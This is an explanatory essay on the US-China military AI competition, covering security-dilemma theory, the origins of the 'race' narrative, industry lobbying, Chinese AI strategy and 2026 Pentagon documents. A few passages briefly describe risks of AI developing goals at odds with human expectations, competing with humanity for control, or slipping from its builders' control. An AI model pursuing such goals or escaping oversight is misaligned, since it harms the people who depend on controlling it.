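# The US-China military AI arms race: the story, the security dilemma and the risk of escalation

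## What is an AI arms race, and what is a security dilemma?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI across American national security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping that use within the Constitution. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is preparing for "intelligentised warfare", its term for the form of war it expects AI to bring. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that most of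 its AI equipment suppliers were young private technology companies. Each government justifies part of its effort by pointing to the other's, and many people call the result an AI arms race.

### Three contests under one name

People who talk about an "AI race" usually conflate three competitions. One is over military uses of AI, such as software that finds targets, sorts intelligence for commanders or steers drones. Another is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The third is over how many robots and drones a country can build, how fast and at what price.

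American officials and executives move between them freely. An executive order of November 2025 on scientific research, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, describes the United States as being in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House in September 2026, where Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said "we can win safely". The signatories promised to monitor their frontier models, commission outside assessments and preserve America's technological advantage, so a win on those terms would be in frontier models.

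Having the best AI model would not by itself put better weapons in the field. The largest models run in data centres, while a drone has to rely on the small processor it carries, often while the enemy is jamming its radio link. A navy that wants to use AI also needs the right sensor data, crews who trust the system and officers who have reworked their procedures around it. Manufacturing is a separate problem, since a country could train the best model in the world and still import its electric motors. A country that can build a million cheap drones might still lack software that can distinguish a lorry carrying missiles from one carrying food.

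Some civilian capabilities have military uses. A model that writes excellent code can help break into an enemy's networks, and a firm that already makes civilian drones can switch to military ones quickly. But progress in chatbots in China or the United States is poor evidence about either country's missiles or shipyards.

### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which two states build up arms faster than usual, each in response to the other. Britain and Germany were in one before the First World War. Germany began to build a large battle fleet in the late 1890s, Britain responded with a costly programme of dreadnoughts (big-gun battleships), and planners in each country counted the other's ships.

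Ordinary modernisation differs from an arms race. Every armed force replaces worn-out equipment, and most buy new technology as useful as radio or the jet engine whether or not a particular rival does. Two air forces that replace old aircraft on schedule are not racing, even if both end up with far better aircraft.

Mutual reaction is the harder test to apply. If American and Chinese purchases of drones both climb, the two countries may be reacting to each other, or both may have drawn the same lesson from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that arms race dynamics are "already observable". In their account, smaller wars contribute much to these dynamics because armies try out AI on the battlefield, the results spread, and military competition speeds up. That process could lead to a true race or to two states buying similar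 weapons without reacting to each other, and only the record of weapons and budgets can distinguish the two.

### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even if neither wants a war. The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition scholars of international politics call anarchy. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new reason to worry. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) points out that new weapons, a higher state of alert or a new alliance can set off this cycle.

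The British historian Herbert Butterfield had nearly the same idea at the same time. In *History and Human Relations* (1951) he called it "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had described life without government as a war of all against all. A government knows that it means no harm, so it finds it hard to believe that anyone could honestly be afraid of it. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen ever overcoming this mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed.

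Most scholars now use the American political scientist Robert Jervis's version of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain before 1914 had no such purely defensive option. It needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough to do that could also block another country's trade and cut off its colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged this argument half correct because it ignored the German colonies and merchant ships that Britain could seize in any quarrel.

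According to Jervis, the dilemma is sharpest for a state that would lose most if it held back and its rival did not. Jervis's example is the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got there first. Jay Clayton, one of the heads of a new federal group that coordinates AI policy, has made a similar argument. Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»* reports that Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that not being first raises both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries.

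### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

Some defensive measures frighten a state's neighbours more than others. If they all caused equal fear, war would be far more common. Jervis explained the variation with two variables. The first, the offence-defence balance, is whether existing technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. The second is whether other states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

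The offence-defence balance affects arms races by changing how much it costs each state to respond to the other's build-up. In a hypothetical example, one state spends $100 million on additional forces. If defence is cheap, its neighbour can restore its safety for $50 million, the first state can respond with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking as total spending approaches $200 million. If offence has the advantage and each response costs 50% more than the last, the first three moves cost $100 million, $150 million and $225 million, and the amounts keep growing.

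The balance also affects what happens in a crisis, because a state that expects the attacker to win has reason to strike first, even if it is mistaken. European leaders before 1914 remembered Bismarck's quick victories and assumed that the next war would also reward the attacker. They armed heavily and hurried to mobilise when the crisis came, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

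Nobody has settled whether military AI favours attack or defence, and Kempkey and colleagues leave the question open. Cheap drones can destroy an attacker's tanks, which seems to help defenders, but they can also fly deep into a country and burn aircraft on the runway. A similar debate followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Analysts noticed that missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing $500,000, and some concluded that the defence had regained the advantage. Closer study of the war cast doubt on that, and Jervis declined to give a firm verdict.

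The clearest example of a defensive arm is a fort, which can stop an army but can't invade another country. When offensive and defensive arms are easy to tell apart, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning because it must first build a different kind of force. States can also agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack. Diplomats tried at length to do this at disarmament talks between the world wars, with little success. The Spaniard Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive according to "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged to one category or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Jervis leaned towards Simon's view but granted that circumstances can change how a weapon is used. Egypt could attack Israel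 in 1973 only because anti-aircraft missiles, which are normally defensive, protected its troops.

Jervis put the two variables together and got four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often settle on levels of arms that suit both |
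| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The same program that recognises warships in satellite images can help a defender spot an invasion fleet or help an attacker choose which ships to sink. Jervis could assume that attack weapons would take a fair amount of time to build and that rivals would notice. But an overnight software update can turn a drone that follows vehicles into one that hits them, without changing anything a satellite could see. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature among its differences from nuclear technology.

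Hardware can still show whether some weapons are offensive or defensive. A short-range interceptor fixed to the roof of an air base doesn't threaten any country's capital, whatever software it runs. The distinction is least clear for targeting and planning software, and for the long-range drones that can carry out its plans. These belong in the top row of the table, and the argument about drones and tanks is about which column to put them in.

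Better inspection would help only to a point. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the dilemma to an uncertainty that no one can remove entirely, since weapons are ambiguous symbols and no government can be certain of another's intentions. Even a correct judgment of those intentions may not stay correct, because a peaceful government can fall or change its aims.

### Fear or ambition

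A government can interpret a rival's arming through two models, which imply opposite responses. In the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear, so threats make it worse and reassurance can ease it. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model because it explains how states that want only safety can end up competing and even fighting. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis gives the example of a state that seeks nuclear weapons because it fears the United States, and that will see American sanctions and threats as proof that its fear was sound. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an ambitious rival who exploits weakness, so firmness prevents it. The usual example is the 1930s, when Britain and France kept a restrained military posture that might well have satisfied a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler wanted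 more territory. It is hard to tell which model applies because a frightened state and an ambitious one may buy exactly the same weapons.

### A general-purpose technology with a new official name

These theories are about weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that hospitals and banks use as well as militaries. Hatz found that scholars therefore tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong term for the whole competition in AI, and many call it a "technology race" instead. They also accept that this race could include an arms race in military applications.

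The choice of words matters because civilian and military advances affect rivals differently. American patients may benefit if China develops better AI for reading medical scans, but the US Navy loses if China develops better AI for finding American submarines. An analyst who counts every data centre as a weapon will mistake ordinary economic growth for a military threat. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real threat, because an army may license the same model that a bank uses, and there is no clear line between the civilian and military copies.

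American law defines AI very broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Both a film recommender and a targeting system fit that definition.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition for now, gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one, and leaves older documents as they are.

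Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with the new usage. An American official who now speaks of leading the world in SI may just mean leading it in AI. The pledge that Amodei and the other executives signed that day is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the systems it covers include the frontier models their companies already sell.

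## Where did the story of a US-China AI race come from?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's goal was to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States faced a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

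*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications along with government and think-tank documents, and traced the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. The paper argues that the choice of words matters because "arms race" and "cold war", unlike "competition", present the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

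Some of the works they reviewed defend that step, arguing that AI has both military and civilian uses and that software is harder to keep inside a border than a missile. The political scientist Michael Horowitz feared that the United States would take its military superiority for granted and fall behind, as Britain's Royal Navy did with aircraft carriers in the mid-twentieth century.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, wrote that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many members came from the technology industry. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer Pentagon ties with commercial AI firms, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. President Joe Biden's administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022.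 Jason Matheny, one of the people behind them, had worked at the commission.

### The belief that the first to AGI wins

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after those controls, and senior officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Many in Washington's policy circles came to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could impose their will on every rival. Axios reported in January 2025 that "every background conversation" its reporters had held with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

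*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine and breaks it into steps. AI systems first become good enough to do AI research themselves. Progress then speeds up for whoever owns the best system, so a small lead widens. The leader uses its better AI for military research and develops capabilities no rival can match, such as vast drone swarms, a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. It can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The doctrine depends on every step holding and on the builders keeping control of what they have built.

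People who accept the doctrine believe that finishing a few months behind could mean defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* circulated widely in 2024, thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The Americans who wanted to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb reasoned in much the same way, although a hydrogen bomb could not help design a better one.

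The doctrine became an official recommendation in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

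Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on taking office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that Trump was right. Sacks argued that Biden's order had held American companies back with no regard for whether China would restrain its own. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes the cover's tagline, "Winning the Race", and the plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

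By then "winning" meant something different. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American chips, models and standards. Biden's officials had tried to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would reach AGI first. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. He and Biden's officials both justified their policies by the race, so governments can agree that there is a race and still choose different policies.

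### The companies that promoted it

Technology companies had told this story almost from the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, collected examples with Lu, Snell and Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Lu's article in *Transformer* draws on that paper.

The earliest example is from 2017. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

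In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned them that if they restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, American firms would "fall behind Chinese competitors".

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, from building data centres faster to loosening copyright rules for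 training data.

Military suppliers stood to gain contracts from the story of a race. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War".

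The companies have used the race most persistently to argue against regulation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race makes technical precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". In the Senate's hearings of 2023 and 2024, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. At the first hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer asked senators for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has found the same argument in disputes over antitrust and privacy law.

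In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts the supporters' aim of national security but argues that removing rules would not serve it. Its main evidence is that leads in AI don't last. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That is a good reason not to trade permanent safeguards for a temporary lead. But someone who fears China could cite the same figures to show how close behind it is, and a believer in the dominance doctrine would reply that leads will last once AI does the research.

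In September 2026, some of the story's best-known promoters called for a slowdown. Amodei proposed that companies deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and Altman endorsed the idea. Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He was now using the race argument against some of the companies that had promoted it in Washington. Amodei still believed in the race and wanted to restrict China's access to chips. Not every executive supported a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues note that a month earlier, Zuckerberg had called for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

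### An interested party can be right

The critics of the story have ties of their own, which Transformer discloses. Transformer, which Hashim edits, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that was until recently called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist. A funder that worries about AI disasters has some reason to favour work that weakens the case against safety rules. But the foundation's money has also helped to build the story, because it paid for research at RAND and Georgetown's CSET, two of the institutions that Lu credits with persuading the Biden administration that it was in a race to AGI.

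People who profit from a warning may still be right, so their motive is a reason to check the warning but doesn't make it false. Some of the critics whom He and Heeks reviewed accept that the story's promoters sincerely believe it, and others grant that it rests partly on real security concerns. The best objection to Altman's 2017 claim is that no Chinese AGI project on that scale has come to light since, whether or not OpenAI wanted money.

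During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither gap existed. He and Heeks found writers who thought Americans were overestimating China in the same way, and who pointed out that the United States had produced 61 notable AI models in a year to China's 15. That comparison is now out of date. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, though nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. It is now hard to argue that China is too weak to be in a race, and sceptics have a better argument that Beijing wants something else.

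### What Beijing is pursuing

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, argued that China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and make the economy less dependent on low-cost exports, and that most of their influential advisers doubted AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the real race to AGI was among American companies, which used the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

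Chinese planning documents mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the fullest statement of the national strategy, is about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. VandeHei gives its target as 90% of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor. But Business Standard's *Beyond AI* points out that the planners put AI alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

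China has domestic reasons to develop AI. Its population has fallen for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. With a shrinking and aging population, its government would want robots and automated clinics even if it were not competing with the United States.

The evidence from spending is more mixed. According to a *New York Times* report that the Greek news site Enikos summarises in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (2026), economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. By comparison, private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. President Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs and researchers in February 2026 to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major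 projects. Yet the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led push to AGI of the kind Silicon Valley imagines. Beijing would find such a pool harder to hide than a laboratory, because the companies that lost scarce advanced chips to it would notice.

China's AI laboratories are harder to fit into the sceptics' account. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have all declared AGI as a goal. In July 2026 Z.AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Building such systems is the first step of the dominance doctrine. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI reaches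 its decisions. In June the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described other Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improvement.

There are reasons to be cautious about these declarations. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, suggests that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first define AGI and say whom they mean by China. Funding is better evidence than slogans, and Z.AI had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that chip shortages and Beijing's preferences have led Chinese developers to focus on efficiency, adoption and physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) sets out this view.

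The most disputed phrase is in the Five-Year Plan, which says that China would "explore development paths" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Sceptics preferred the second reading, which was a safe one in 2017. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this reading no longer holds, because the new plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk has the stronger argument about what the term means, but a promise to "explore" is a weaker commitment than a 90% target for adoption.

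Chinese scientists may also have a different idea of AGI. ChinaTalk reports that many of them expect human-level intelligence to require experience of the physical world through robots, and do not expect software to improve itself in a sudden burst. If Beijing did decide to race, American officials watching for giant training runs might not recognise its work as part of a race.

### What has changed since September 2026

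In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a competitor. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that when Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", the ministry said it respected the American wording. The ministry itself kept saying "artificial intelligence".

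In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. China's internet regulator had already written in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control.

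The *Qiushi* article gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether there is a race. It treated superintelligence as a danger and announced no plan to build it, but it did not ask anyone to slow down either. Some Chinese readers took it as the journal's own opinion. Sceptics had based their case partly on the claim that Beijing did not believe in superintelligence, and that claim is now harder to maintain. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion is possible has reason to want safeguards, but also to worry about who gets there first.

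According to the post, Chinese companies now seem to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they expect human-level AI without accepting the American conclusion that whoever builds it first wins everything. In October, Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The evidence since then does not overturn that judgment about the Chinese state, but it does show that at least some people in China are trying to build superintelligence.

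China can pursue a strategy of adoption and still compete. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar who thinks America's pursuit of superintelligence is a bubble, wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di borrows Mao's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside. Sacks defined victory in similar terms, as a world that runs on American technology, so both countries are plainly racing for global adoption.

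### Could the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", but accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might one day let a leader make its advantage permanent. The fiction is that China is already racing for that advantage, and the danger is that Americans who believe this will give China reason to start. They would spend more, restrict China's access to technology and talk of dominance. Officials in Beijing would then conclude that they couldn't let the United States get there first, which would make the original belief true.

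*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also warns that the arms race framing is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation reinforce each other.

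The usual reply to the concern that American racing might provoke China is that China would race anyway, so American restraint would only give away the lead. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes this position as more common than openly admitting the risk of provocation. Both accounts predict that China will do more over time, so growth in Chinese AI alone doesn't show which is right. Better evidence of provocation would be a shift in Beijing's aims, for example from adopting AI to building AGI, soon after an American move, with Chinese officials citing that move in documents they did not write for foreigners.

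By that standard, the evidence so far is suggestive at best. The clearest case is Mythos, an Anthropic system that automatically finds security flaws in software. Beijing reacted to its release in 2026 with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had done so. The timing and motive are consistent with China reacting to the American story of a race, but a system that can find holes in Chinese networks would alarm Beijing even without that story. The case is therefore weak evidence that China reacts to the story, though it is good evidence that China reacts to American capabilities.

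Chips look like a better example, because American officials imposed the 2022 controls partly because they believed in the race, and Beijing has since put more effort into making its own chips. Even here the cause is mixed, since China had already named semiconductors as a priority in its plan for 2021 to 2025. There is also some testimony from China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the Action Plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark proves little, but it describes how talk of a race in one country weakens people in the other who would rather avoid one.

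The most telling development would be a Chinese decision to pool the country's advanced chips for a single AGI project. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would look right if that decision followed new American restrictions or an American Manhattan Project for AI, and internal documents showed that this was the reason. A decision made while Washington was easing controls and slowing its own laboratories would instead be the best evidence yet that China would race anyway.

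## What do the two governments say about military advantage?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, issued two documents two weeks apart. In the first he ordered the armed forces to pursue "Military AI Dominance", while the second describes America's goal as "not to dominate China". Chinese officials condemn any attempt to gain absolute military dominance through AI, but also promise a world-class military by mid-century. Each government has to decide which of the other's statements to believe.

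Some of these statements matter more than others. A US law can outlast the president who signs it, but a new president or defence secretary can cancel a predecessor's orders in a day. A strategy paper sets aims for officials but doesn't provide funding. Speeches and television interviews aren't binding, though they may show what a leader wants. The best-known American statements on military AI are orders, strategies and speeches. In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so a Party document can matter more than a statute.

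### An order to hurry

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Hegseth to senior commanders and officials. Hegseth told them that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

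Hegseth chose seven projects to set the pace. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways to fight with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that perform multi-step tasks, for work from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

The line most likely to alarm a foreign reader is Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. His view is defensible, because a commander who waits years for a perfect system may face an enemy who did not wait. But a rival who reads it will expect American forces to field systems that sometimes act in unintended ways, and will have to plan for that in a crisis.

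The public text of the strategy does not mention China, but the strategy also has a classified annex. Hegseth attributed the race to the speed of American companies. He used the phrase "AI arms race" only once, in an instruction to buy systems whose parts are easy to replace. In most of the memorandum, he tries to hurry his own officials.

Other parts of the Pentagon have since taken up the same language. In an April 2026 announcement, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, Department of the Air Force officials promised to maintain "air and space dominance from the boardroom to the battlefield".

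### A limited aim towards China

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, dated 23 January 2026, is much calmer. Its case for deterring China starts from trade. It says the Indo-Pacific will soon make up more than half of the world economy, and that a country that dominated the region could shut Americans out of it. It describes China as the strongest state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century, with a fast and large military build-up. The Pentagon therefore wants to stop China from dominating America or its allies, but says it does not want to humiliate China or change its government. It also wants more talks with the PLA. Its main military plan is a "denial defense", which would place forces able to make an attack fail along the island chain from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

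Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) described the strategy's tone as softer than in earlier years. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* also found notable differences in how the Pentagon discussed China, but said that deterring China remained important.

The two January documents can be reconciled, because a government may want the best military technology in the world and still use it only to keep a rival from attacking. But nobody in Beijing can verify that intention, and the defence strategy contains grounds for suspicion. Besides the island defences, the Pentagon wants to be able to carry out "devastating strikes" anywhere in the world, directly from the United States. In Jervis's terms, the island defences resemble a fort, while the long-range strike capability is a weapon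 of attack. The Pentagon also wants a "favorable balance of military power" in the region, which would put China at a disadvantage.

American doctrine also contains restraints. One is Directive 3000.09, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University and does not speak for the Chinese government, credits Washington for the directive in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Because the directive is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, a defence secretary can rewrite it. In January Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

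### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth told junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Quantico marine base in Virginia that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. The American military has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and it last added one in 2019, for space. In April, according to DefenseScoop, Hegseth had told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing one. By September he wanted a command led by a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate armed service.

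According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth explained the command's purpose by saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt, because no single type of drone wins wars. He wants to link buying equipment with using it in the field, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can learn from combat and change their designs quickly. The Pentagon will also create new military specialisms to give people who work with autonomous systems a career path.

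Much of this is still a plan. A team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing for the command, which needs legislation from Congress. The Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component.

Hegseth has given more than one reason for the change. At Quantico he presented the command mainly as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting. In October, at the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army, he said that America faced a near-equal rival engaged in perhaps the largest military build-up in history, and called this an objective fact, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*. He did not name China but clearly meant it. At the same event he outlined a proposed military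 budget of $1.5 trillion.

The lessons of the war in Ukraine would justify the command even if China weren't building up its military, but if the command is a response to China's build-up, it is part of an arms race. Hegseth may well have had both reasons in mind, and his speeches alone can't show which mattered more.

### Trump and Bessent on winning

When Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", he did not define winning. He could have meant markets, frontier models or wars.

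The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He was talking about companies' frontier models and cyberattacks, not battlefields. In the same interview he praised the understanding Trump and Xi had just reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, and insisted that competition would not affect it. He also guessed that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and supported tighter limits on its access to them.

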